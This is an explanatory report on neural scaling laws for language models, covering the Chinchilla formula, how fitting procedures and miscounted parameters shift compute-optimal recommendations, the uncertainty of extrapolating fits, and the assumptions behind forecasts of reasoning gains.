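# How reliable neural scaling laws are, and what forecasts of language models' reasoning gains assume

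## What scaling laws say, and what a reasoning forecast adds to them

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts how a model's error falls as the model grows, trains on more data or uses more computing power. The largest language models cost too much to train twice, so developers first train a range of small ones, fit a curve to their errors, and use it to decide how big the large model should be and how much text to train it on. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) describe this as a common way to choose a model's architecture and training settings in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law studies.

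Forecasters also use these curves to estimate how well models will do mathematics or write programs in two years' time, assuming that error falls predictably with compute and that compute grows at a known pace. The estimate needs much more than the curve, and the curve itself is an empirical regularity with limits. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, treat scaling laws as a finding about an idealized limit, whose assumptions can break when data, model size or compute runs short.

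### Parameters, tokens, loss and FLOPs

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. N is the number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a word averaged about 1.4 tokens. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that did.

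The loss is the average penalty for those probabilities, so lower is better. The penalty for a single token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 2.30 for one tenth.

Compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that training takes, each one an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Its link to N and D comes from counting. To process one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOPs. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward step, another 4N. So one token costs 6N, and a whole run costs

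C = 6ND

The count leaves out some operations, such as the part of attention that takes more compute as the text gets longer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared it with a fuller count for models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two differed by at most about 10 percent.

### A straight line, and why it bends

Kaplan's team found that when data and training time were ample, the loss followed a power law in model size, L = (N₀/N)^0.076, where N₀ is a constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

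log L = 0.076 log N₀ − 0.076 log N

which is a straight line of slope −0.076 when both axes are logarithmic. In practical terms, multiplying N by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor, whatever N was to begin with. Doubling the parameters takes 5 percent off the loss of a model with a million parameters, and 5 percent off the loss of one with a billion. Hence the appeal of laying a ruler through the results of small models and reading off the results of large ones.

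The line cannot go on for ever, as Kaplan and colleagues noted. A pure power law heads for a loss of zero, which would require predicting every word with certainty, and nobody can do that for a sentence beginning "My favourite colour is". In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) therefore added a constant to the power law when they fitted it to the losses of models of images, video and mathematics problems. The constant is the irreducible loss, E, which the fitted loss approaches but never goes below. The rest of the loss is the reducible loss.

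With the constant E included, the slope on logarithmic axes becomes −α(L − E)/L, where α is the exponent of the power law. When the loss L is far above the floor E, the slope is close to −α and the plot looks straight. When only a tenth of the loss is still reducible, the slope is −α/10 and the curve looks nearly flat. Plotting L − E instead of L restores the straight line, but this requires knowing E, which has to be estimated in the same fit. Henighan and colleagues estimated E at about 3.12 nats per token for images of 8 by 8 pixels. They could not get a meaningful estimate for language even from the largest models of 2020, presumably because the losses of those models were still too far above the floor for the curve to bend visibly.

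Further scale can still help after a loss curve flattens. When the same team further trained its image models to classify pictures, the classification loss kept falling with model size, even past the point where the loss on the images themselves had levelled off.

### Splitting a budget between parameters and tokens

The 2020 work on language set out to measure what the loss depends on: the model's architecture, its size, the data, the compute. It found that scale mattered far more than shape. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind asked a narrower question two years later. Given a fixed number of FLOPs, how large should the model be, and how many tokens should it see? They trained over 400 models, arrived at a different split from Kaplan's, and tested it by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher,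 which had four times the parameters and saw about a fifth of the tokens. Chinchilla won on nearly every task, and its name has stuck to the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor. The second term is the loss added by finite model size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal. The third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The coefficients A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Because the terms are added together, increasing only the parameters or only the tokens cannot bring the loss down to E. With D fixed, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of E + B/D^β.

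The best split of a budget follows in a few lines. Fix C, so that D = C/(6N), and put this into the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more tokens. Replacing D by C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

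N* = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

so N* is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)), and by the same steps D* is proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). It may look odd that the data exponent β decides how fast the model should grow. The reason is that a large β makes the data term shrink quickly, so fewer extra tokens are needed and more of the budget can go to parameters. If the two exponents are equal, both powers are one half, and a hundredfold budget calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

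Along this best path, both reducible terms fall in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The two-variable formula therefore reduces to a single curve of loss against compute, the kind of curve that forecasts start from.

### What ten times the compute buys

An example needs values for the five constants. The rounded ones in the 2022 paper fit its own data poorly, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed. They recovered 240 data points from one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values N* grows as C^0.513, D* grows as C^0.487, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.178). Starting from Chinchilla's own budget, 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion or 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs, the formula gives:

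| Compute (FLOPs) | Best N | Best D | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.88 × 10²³ | 73 billion | 1.34 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5.88 × 10²⁴ | 238 billion | 4.12 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 5.88 × 10²⁵ | 774 billion | 12.7 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |

Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the reducible loss. This is a small share of the total loss. The first tenfold increase removes 0.053 nats, or 2.7 percent, and the second only 0.035. The typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the actual next token rises from 13.9 percent to 14.6 percent with the first tenfold increase, and the floor at E corresponds to 16.2 percent. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for E alone, so the third decimals in the table are more precise than the estimates justify.

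A pure power law with the compute exponent that Kaplan's team reported, 0.050, would cut the total loss by 11 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, indefinitely. The data sets differ, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but most of the gap comes from the floor, which a pure power law lacks. If a lab used the whole of the first tenfold increase to add parameters, leaving the tokens at 1.34 trillion, the loss would fall to 1.930 instead of the 1.921 that a balanced run would reach. A balanced run could reach 1.930 with only 6.4 times the original compute.

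The best split in the table is 16 to 18 tokens per parameter, close to the rule of thumb of 20 that practitioners took from Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found three possible ways of counting the original models' parameters, with counts up to 15 percent apart, and the ratio stayed near 20 under all three. According to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026), labs still often train the largest model in a family near the compute-optimal split but deliberately train smaller ones on far more data.

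That practice, called over-training, makes sense because the rule of 20 minimizes training loss for a given training budget without accounting for the cost of running the model afterwards, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Its extreme example is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Taken at face value, the refitted formula predicts a loss of about 2.02 for such a model, against 1.97 for the best split of the same compute between parameters and tokens. The best split would need a model ten times as large, which would make every answer ten times as expensive to generate.

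### Three places to spend compute

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Until about 2024, developers used nearly all their compute for pretraining. They now also use it in two other ways, neither of which the Chinchilla formula includes.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can train a model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. The pretrained model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution earns a reward according to whether its final answer is right. The algorithm subtracts the average of the 16 rewards from each reward, then changes the parameters to make the better-than-average solutions more probable and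 the worse ones less probable. If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

RL initially used little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues cite figures showing that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through RL for reasoning, with the largest advances where answers are easy to verify.

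RL researchers usually track a different measure, the share of problems that the model solves. This share cannot exceed 100 percent, so a power law falling towards a floor is an awkward fit. Khatri's team instead uses an S-shaped curve that rises towards a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a simpler alternative, a straight line against the logarithm of compute, on the grounds that most training runs end long before any plateau appears.

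Compute is also used during inference, when the finished model answers a question. Generating a token needs only the forward step, about 2N FLOPs, but a model that reasons at length before answering generates many tokens. A model of Chinchilla's size that wrote 10,000 of them would use about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per answer, and after 420 million such answers it would have used as much compute as its pretraining did. A user can also increase accuracy by having the model make several attempts and choosing among them. A benchmark score combines the effects of all three uses of compute.

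### From a loss curve to a dated score

A reasoning forecast might take the form "models will score X on this mathematics test by date Y", where the test could be FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems that Epoch AI tracks on its *AI in math* page. A loss curve alone is not enough to predict X, because a model with a lower loss need not score higher on every subject. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every collection of text in one standard evaluation set, including a collection of mathematics questions, and it scored higher on 51 of the 57 subjects in the multiple-choice exam MMLU. But it scored 32 percent in college mathematics, where Gopher scored 37, and did slightly worse in formal logic. Guessing gives 25 percent on MMLU, so some of this shortfall may be noise.

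A curve of loss against compute has no dates in it either. Some forecasters avoid the loss altogether and extend a line through past test scores, but the line will continue only if whatever produced the past scores continues too. Set out in order, the full route from a loss curve to X and Y rests on these assumptions:

1. The fit is right, in that the training runs, the formula and the fitting procedure yielded constants close to the true ones.
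2. Those constants still apply outside the regime of the fit, meaning the range of data, architectures, training recipes and compute that the measured runs covered.
3. A given fall in loss on general text produces a predictable rise in the share of test questions that a model answers correctly.
4. The same conversion works for hard problems with many steps, including tests on which small models score near zero and larger ones may improve abruptly, a pattern known as emergence.
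5. Further spending on reinforcement learning keeps raising scores at the rate seen so far, or along a curve whose ceiling the forecaster can estimate.
6. Longer reasoning and additional attempts keep paying off when the model answers.
7. The inputs, from chips, electricity and money to text and checkable problems, keep growing fast enough to reach the required scale by date Y.

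## Fitting a scaling law: how the procedure changes the answer

A loss forecast depends on the constants in its formula, which researchers estimate with a fitting procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants in the Chinchilla formula from more than 400 trained models. But at the compute of a large 2024 model, the optimal number of parameters under their published formula is about a third of the number under a better fit to the same data. Two years before Hoffmann's paper, Kaplan's team had studied the same kind of model, and their conclusion led developers to build models several times too large for the text they trained on.

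### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann's team estimated the exponent a in N* ∝ C^a, which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute, in three ways.

One procedure starts with a fixed set of model sizes. The team trained models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each four times for different lengths of time, and plotted loss against compute for every run. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted the size of its model. A straight line fitted to these sizes against compute, on logarithmic axes, had a slope of 0.50.

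Another procedure, IsoFLOP, holds compute fixed. The team chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and trained models of many sizes at each. Small models trained on a lot of text and large models trained on little both have high losses, so the losses at each budget form a valley when plotted against log N. The team fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and fitted a line through the nine lowest points, which had a slope of 0.49.

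The last procedure fits all five constants to the final losses of all the runs. An optimizer searches for the values that minimize the Huber loss between the predicted and observed losses. The Huber loss squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which keeps a few bad runs from distorting the fit. Because such a search can stop at a poor local solution, the team repeated it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result, which gave 0.46.

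The exponents look close, but at Gopher's compute budget the procedure with fixed model sizes gave an optimal size of 67 billion parameters, while the direct fit gave 40 billion. The team built Chinchilla near the higher figure. The direct fit matters most to a forecaster because it is the only one of the three procedures that estimates E and so predicts a loss. The other two show how to divide the compute budget, but need a further curve to predict how good the model will be.

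### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan's team had put the exponent at 0.73. Given ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas the Chinchilla paper recommends multiplying both by about 3.2. GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, although MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters, is about three times the size of GPT-3.

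Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's team because of the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all runs, so short runs ended before the rate had come down, and their losses were higher than they needed to be. Two papers from 2024 found that this explains little of the difference.

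Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, needed almost no new training runs. A language model begins with an embedding table, which turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the network. Kaplan's team left this table out of N. Its size is proportional to d, whereas the rest of the network grows roughly as d³ if depth increases in step with width. The table therefore grows as the cube root of the rest:

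N_total = N_rest + ω N_rest^(1/3)

For Chinchilla's models, ω is about 47,500, so the embedding table makes up half of a model with ten million other parameters and 1 percent of one with ten billion. Leaving the table out greatly understates the size of small models but hardly changes that of large ones, so the counted size grows faster with compute than the real size.

Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial losses for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, counted parameters as Kaplan did, without the embeddings, and fitted a power law for how the best model size grows with compute. The exponent was 0.74 with Chinchilla's published constants and 0.78 with the re-fitted ones, although the formula that produced the losses has an exponent near 0.5. They also trained five real models with fewer than five million parameters, and those runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with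 the embeddings counted and 0.74 without them.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took the more expensive route. They repeated Kaplan's experiment on two collections of web text, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and then changed the procedure step by step:

| Procedure | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
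|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Like the embedding table, it makes up a larger share of small models than of large ones. Ignoring it understates the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models in the study and by about 90 percent for the smallest.

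Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan's team gave every model the same warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For the smallest models, this was as much text as their entire best run, so they had to train past their optimum to finish the warm-up. The batch size, the amount of text used for each update, had a similar effect. At half a million tokens per update, a small model's best run lasts only a few hundred updates. Kaplan's team had noticed the batch-size problem and corrected for it afterwards, which lowered the exponent from a raw 0.88 to the published 0.73.

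Both papers find that counting is the largest single cause of the discrepancy, but they disagree about how much it leaves unexplained. Porian and colleagues have the stronger case because they start from the raw exponent of 0.88 and explain the whole gap. The miscounted last layer, the long warm-up and the untuned optimizer all distort the results less as models get larger. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest compute budgets and barely changed it at the largest. This uneven distortion changes the slope of the fitted line, and extrapolation extends the error to larger scales.

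The quality of the fit would not have exposed the mistake. R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was 0.998 and 0.999 for the two fits that followed Kaplan's method, and 0.998 and 0.997 for the fully corrected ones.

### Re-fitting Chinchilla's own data

The direct fit's constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's scale, while the other two procedures implied about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues, whose re-fit supplied the constants for the worked example of ten times the compute, found two causes of this discrepancy.

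One cause was a bug, which the Chinchilla team confirmed. Their program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the quantity being minimized so small that the optimizer stopped before reaching the best values. Stopping early also made the error bars implausibly narrow. The 2022 paper gives a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a, a precision that would take some 600,000 training runs. The other cause was rounding. The paper prints β as 0.28, while its source files contain 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens the rounding alone raises the data term by about 13 percent.

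Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, illustrates the effect on a real decision. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train it, so C/6 is 6.33 × 10²⁴ in the formula for the best model size, N* = G(C/6)^a. The published, rounded constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28) give a = 0.452 and G = 1.34. The re-fitted constants give a = 0.513 and G = 0.120. The token count is D = C/(6N).

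| Constants | Best N | Best D | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 213 billion | 29.7 trillion | 139 | 1.817 |
| Published, unrounded | 273 billion | 23.2 trillion | 85 | 1.811 |
| Re-fitted | 619 billion | 10.2 trillion | 17 | 1.892 |

Meta's choice of 405 billion parameters lies between the two recommendations. The gap between them comes from extrapolation. Both sets of constants give the same optimal model size at a budget of about 10¹⁸ FLOPs. At 3 × 10²¹, the largest budget among the IsoFLOP runs, the optimal size from the re-fit is already 1.6 times that from the original fit, and at Llama's budget it is 2.9 times as large.

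The re-fit is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that, for runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs and more, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. They also left out five runs that used very little text for their model size, which the formula could not fit. Including them with the other 240 raises E from 1.82 to 1.89 and β from 0.37 to 0.45.

### Parabolas that miss the minimum

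Many laboratories avoid the direct fit, which requires an awkward search. DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all used the IsoFLOP procedure, which only requires fitting parabolas and straight lines. Czech and colleagues showed in March 2026 that this procedure can give the wrong answer even when the losses contain no noise and follow the Chinchilla formula exactly.

The reason is that a valley in the Chinchilla formula is not a parabola. Let x = ln(N/N*) be the distance from the best size, and let P be the loss added by finite model size at the optimum. With compute fixed, the loss near the bottom of the valley is

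L = L_min + ½αP(α+β)x² + ⅙αP(β²−α²)x³ + …

The squared term is the parabola. The cubed term vanishes when α and β are equal, and otherwise makes one side of the valley steeper than the other. A parabola is symmetric, so when it is fitted to a lopsided valley, its lowest point shifts towards the gentler side.

The error grows with the range of model sizes sampled. Under the published Chinchilla formula, sampling from half to twice the best size makes the recommended token count at 10²⁴ FLOPs 0.3 percent too low, and sampling from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size makes it 5 percent too low. If α is three times β, the wider range gives an error of 23 percent. The error is the same percentage at every compute budget, so it affects only the coefficient and can't be detected by checking the exponent alone.

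Off-centre sampling is a separate problem. Nobody knows the best size before running the experiment, so the sampled sizes may lie mostly to one side of it. If they are off by the same factor at every budget, again only the coefficient is wrong. If the offset changes as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with the distance of the extrapolation. Narrowing the range to reduce the error from lopsidedness makes the error from off-centre sampling worse, because fewer of the samples fall near the true minimum.

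As a real case, Czech and colleagues used Llama 3 data points read off Meta's published chart. Their parabola fit gave the same token exponent Meta had reported, 0.537. Extended to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, it recommended about 60 percent more tokens than a direct fit to the same points. They estimated that the best split of compute between model size and tokens would reach the same loss with 6.5 percent less compute, saving about $1.4 million (90 percent interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). The best split is itself estimated from a fit, since nobody has trained the alternative model.

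Unequal exponents caused little of this waste. In the direct fit to Llama's data, α and β are nearly the same, and a simulation with those exponents and a deliberate drift in the sampling produced only 0.2 percent waste. Most of the waste came from particular data points. After the researchers removed points far to one side of a minimum, and whole budgets at which the loss curve had no clear curvature, the parabolas and the direct fit agreed almost exactly. The same filtering on Chinchilla's data reduced the estimated waste from 38 percent to 12.5 percent but did not eliminate it.

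The more thorough repair is to improve the direct fit. For any given α and β, the formula is a sum of E, A and B with known weights, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of all three in one step. The search then covers only two exponents instead of five constants. In a test on noisy artificial data, with 9,216 fits per method, the worst error in the exponent a was 716 percent for parabolas, 44 percent for Chinchilla's style of direct fit and 34 percent for the two-exponent search. However, this method works with squared errors in the loss itself and does not carry over to the usual Huber loss on logarithms. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) report in *Ambiguous Fits* that the Huber loss extrapolated better in their experience, but this evidence is anecdotal and the question remains unsettled.

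### Choices that few papers report

Even a fit without the problems above involves legitimate choices that researchers can make differently. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and found that only 28 describe how they fitted the curve. Of the papers that report how many data points they used, most used fewer than 50. Li and colleagues then fitted their own laws, varying one choice at a time, to three sets of runs: the recovered Chinchilla data, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and new models with 12 million to a billion parameters.

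The fit window, meaning which runs go into the fit, had some of the largest effects. Keeping only models of up to about 100 million parameters sharply shifted the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. When the fit included only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the recommended ratio for large budgets was below 18, and when it included only runs with at least 22, the ratio was above 22. A researcher who already believes in a certain ratio, and samples on one side of it to save money, will get a law that confirms the belief.

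The search's starting values also affected the fitted law. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a search that started from the published constants ended close to them, although searching from the full grid of starting points found a better fit elsewhere. A replication that starts from the original's constants can therefore reproduce its error. Some data sets are much less sensitive to starting values than others. On the runs of Porian's team, nearly every way of choosing them led to a similar law.

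Changing the functional form or including checkpoints had less clear effects. Forcing α and β to be equal, which fixes the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters at all scales, brought the fits for two of the data sets closer to the published Chinchilla law. Including losses from the middle of training runs along with the final losses often did the same, though Li and colleagues call this effect unreliable. Closeness to the published law is a doubtful standard, however, because that law was fitted with an optimizer that stopped too soon.

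Changing the fitting loss affected the recommended sizes less than most other choices did, but it can considerably change E, the estimated irreducible loss. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the recovered Chinchilla runs with several objectives. Squared errors gave E = 1.91, squared errors in the logarithm gave 1.89, and a Huber loss gave 1.83. With the published 1.69 and the re-fitted 1.82, there are now five estimates of E from one experiment. All the runs have losses well above E, so they constrain it poorly. The same problem affects estimates of the ceilings of the S-shaped curves that researchers fit to reinforcement learning runs.

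### Errors in the plan and errors in the forecast

A fitted scaling law can mislead a developer about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, or a forecaster about the loss that budget will achieve. A fit that gets the division badly wrong often still predicts the loss with only a small error.

If Meta had followed the published constants, it would have trained 213 billion parameters on 29.7 trillion tokens. If the re-fitted formula is correct, that model would have been almost three times too small, and its loss would have been 1.897 instead of the 1.892 of the best split, a difference of 0.3 percent. The difference is small because, near the optimum, the extra loss grows only with the square of the logarithm of the error in size. At this budget, a model that is too large or too small by a factor of two raises the loss by about 0.002 nats.

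In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, the curves of lowest loss against compute from the first and last rows of their table nearly coincide, although the exponent for model size is 0.86 in the first row and 0.52 or lower in the last. This was partly luck, because poor tuning made the small models' losses too high, ignoring the last layer made their compute too low, and the two errors cancelled. Someone using Kaplan's procedure in that range would have forecast loss well but given bad advice on model size.

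An error in a loss forecast can matter even when it is a small percentage of total loss, because E makes up most of that total and scaling does not change E. By the re-fitted formula, the model with 213 billion parameters wastes 32 percent of its compute, since a run that divided its compute well between parameters and data would reach the same loss with 68 percent as much. For Llama's budget, the published formula predicts a loss of 1.817 and the re-fitted formula predicts 1.892, a difference of only 4 percent. But 1.817 is also the re-fit's value for E in the table of constants, so by the re-fitted formula no finite budget can reach the loss that the published one predicts.

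The loss curve is so flat at this scale that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. With 0.075 nats of reducible loss left, falling as C^(−0.178), an error of 0.01 nats corresponds to a factor of about two in compute. The same fit may therefore be off by one percent when used to predict the loss from a given compute budget, but by a large factor when used to predict how much compute, and therefore how many years, it will take to reach a given loss.

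Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much predictions can vary between fits that match the same training runs about equally well. They used four published series of runs, including those of Chinchilla, Llama 3 and Delphi, a 2026 project that forecast losses far beyond its fit. They applied the standard direct fit to each series, then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They compared the predictions at an extrapolation factor of 300, or 300 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The most optimistic and most pessimistic predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

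Part of that spread reflects poor optimization. The standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible, so many other curves could fit the data at least as well. But better optimization does not always resolve the ambiguity. On artificial data, two fits with errors both within 1 percent of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. Such spreads compare the most extreme acceptable fits without estimating how likely each one is, so a typical error should be smaller. Still, they show that a curve extended 300 times past its data is only one of many the data allow.

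### What to ask of a published fit

These questions would have caught most of the errors above:

- Are the individual losses and the code public? Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 17 provide scores or checkpoints and 19 provide analysis code. Besiroglu's team had to estimate Chinchilla's losses from the colours of the dots in a chart.
- Do N and C include the embeddings and the last layer? Fifteen of the 51 papers do not define their variables.
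- Did the smallest models get a warm-up, batch size and learning rate suited to them? If not, the slope is suspect however straight the line looks.
- Does the answer survive without the smallest runs, and without the largest? For an IsoFLOP study, the plots should also show samples on both sides of every minimum.
- Did the optimizer converge? A second optimizer, a stricter stopping rule and several sets of starting values are all cheap compared with training the models.
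- Are the constants printed with enough digits to reproduce the predictions, and are the error bars believable for the number of runs?
- What range of losses do all the nearly equally good fits predict at the target scale, and what range of compute does that imply?
- Has anyone trained a larger model to test the prediction, and how much larger? Porian and colleagues did, and the loss of 2.943 fell on their predicted trend. That run used about three times the compute of the largest ones in their fit, which is little support for an extrapolation by a factor of 300.

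## Checking whether the law holds for other data, architectures and amounts of compute

Even a well-fitted law describes only the kind of training run it was fitted to. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, treat every fit as conditional on one family of architectures, one source of text and one training recipe, because all of these choices affect the fitted constants. Models two years from now will almost certainly differ in at least one of these respects. How much this distorts a forecast depends on which part of the formula changes.

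Along the best split between parameters and tokens, the Chinchilla formula reduces to

L = E + K/C^s

where K is a coefficient and s is about 0.178 in the re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Suppose a new architecture lowers K by 10 percent and changes nothing else. The reducible loss is then 10 percent lower at every scale, which is worth 1.8 times the compute for small and large runs alike. A few cheap runs are enough to find the new K, and the old slope still works.

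A change in the exponent s is worse, because the error grows with the distance extrapolated. If the true exponent is 0.16 and the forecaster uses 0.18, the reducible loss is 5 percent higher than forecast after a tenfold extrapolation and 12 percent higher after a factor of 300. The change is also hard to detect in small runs, since the two slopes look much alike over a narrow range of compute. A change in the law's form is worst, because estimating the constants more precisely doesn't correct it. For example, an extra term may be too small to notice in the measured runs but dominate later.

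### Different text

The irreducible loss depends on the text. Code is more predictable than prose, so a model trained on more code has a lower loss even if it is no more capable. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) warns against directly comparing the training losses of two language models from Marin, a project with public code and logs, because one model had more code in its training data.

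Differences in tokenizers also make losses hard to compare. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its own models and proposed loss as a measure for comparing developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the data but noted that different tokenizers, training methods and data sets give different scores. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published curve corrects for that.

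A standard way to compare models with different tokenizers is to divide the loss by the number of bytes of text instead of the number of tokens. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) used this measure to study how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on another. Changing the training data shifted this relationship, but changing the model's size, context length, tokenizer or optimizer settings hardly affected it, and neither did replacing the Llama architecture with the quite different Mamba. Architecture still matters to a forecast, because a better one can reach the same loss with less compute even if the relationship between the losses stays the same. The result about data matters more for reasoning, because if the next generation of models trains on different text, a given overall loss may go with a different loss on mathematics.

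Kinds of text can also improve at different rates within one model. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models, 85 on each of three data sets, with budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. They divided the loss on one kind of text by the loss on a reference kind and fitted the ratio as a power law:

G = γ C^Δ

Here γ sets the initial gap, and the sign of Δ determines whether it narrows or widens with compute. On questions from MMLU, the gaps narrowed. For models trained on the Nemotron data set, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and technology subjects and from 3.16 to a fitted 1.61 on the humanities, which reduced the gap from 29 percent to 3 percent. Some regional varieties of English caught up with American English and others did not. Varieties with more English speakers online tended to improve faster, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.84. On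 a set of questions about risky behaviour by AI systems, the gaps between groups widened.

These slopes need some caution, because the ratio law leaves out the irreducible loss. If the Nemotron trend continued for another factor of 100, the loss on the humanities would end up 17 percent below that on science, which seems unlikely. Some of the difference in slope may come from different irreducible losses. Still, an average can hide large differences between the parts of a test set. Suppose half of the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.25) and the other half as C^(−0.10). Near the starting scale, the average falls as C^(−0.175). Extended to 300 times the compute, that trend predicts that 37 percent of the reducible loss will remain, close to the true figure of 40 percent. But the fast half has fallen to 24 percent of its starting value and the slow half only to 57 percent, so a forecaster interested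 in mathematics needs to know which half contains it.

### Repeated text

The D in Chinchilla's formula counts every training token as new, even when developers run short of text and train on the same text more than once.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues made the best-known study of this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Up to about four passes worked nearly as well as the same amount of new text, after which the returns faded. They kept the Chinchilla form but replaced D with an effective quantity that saturates as repetitions accumulate:

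D′ = U + U R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are then equivalent to one pass over 3.7U unique tokens, and forty passes to one over about 15U. More repetition never raises the equivalent above about 16U. For a lab with a fixed stock of text, the loss therefore approaches a floor somewhat above E.

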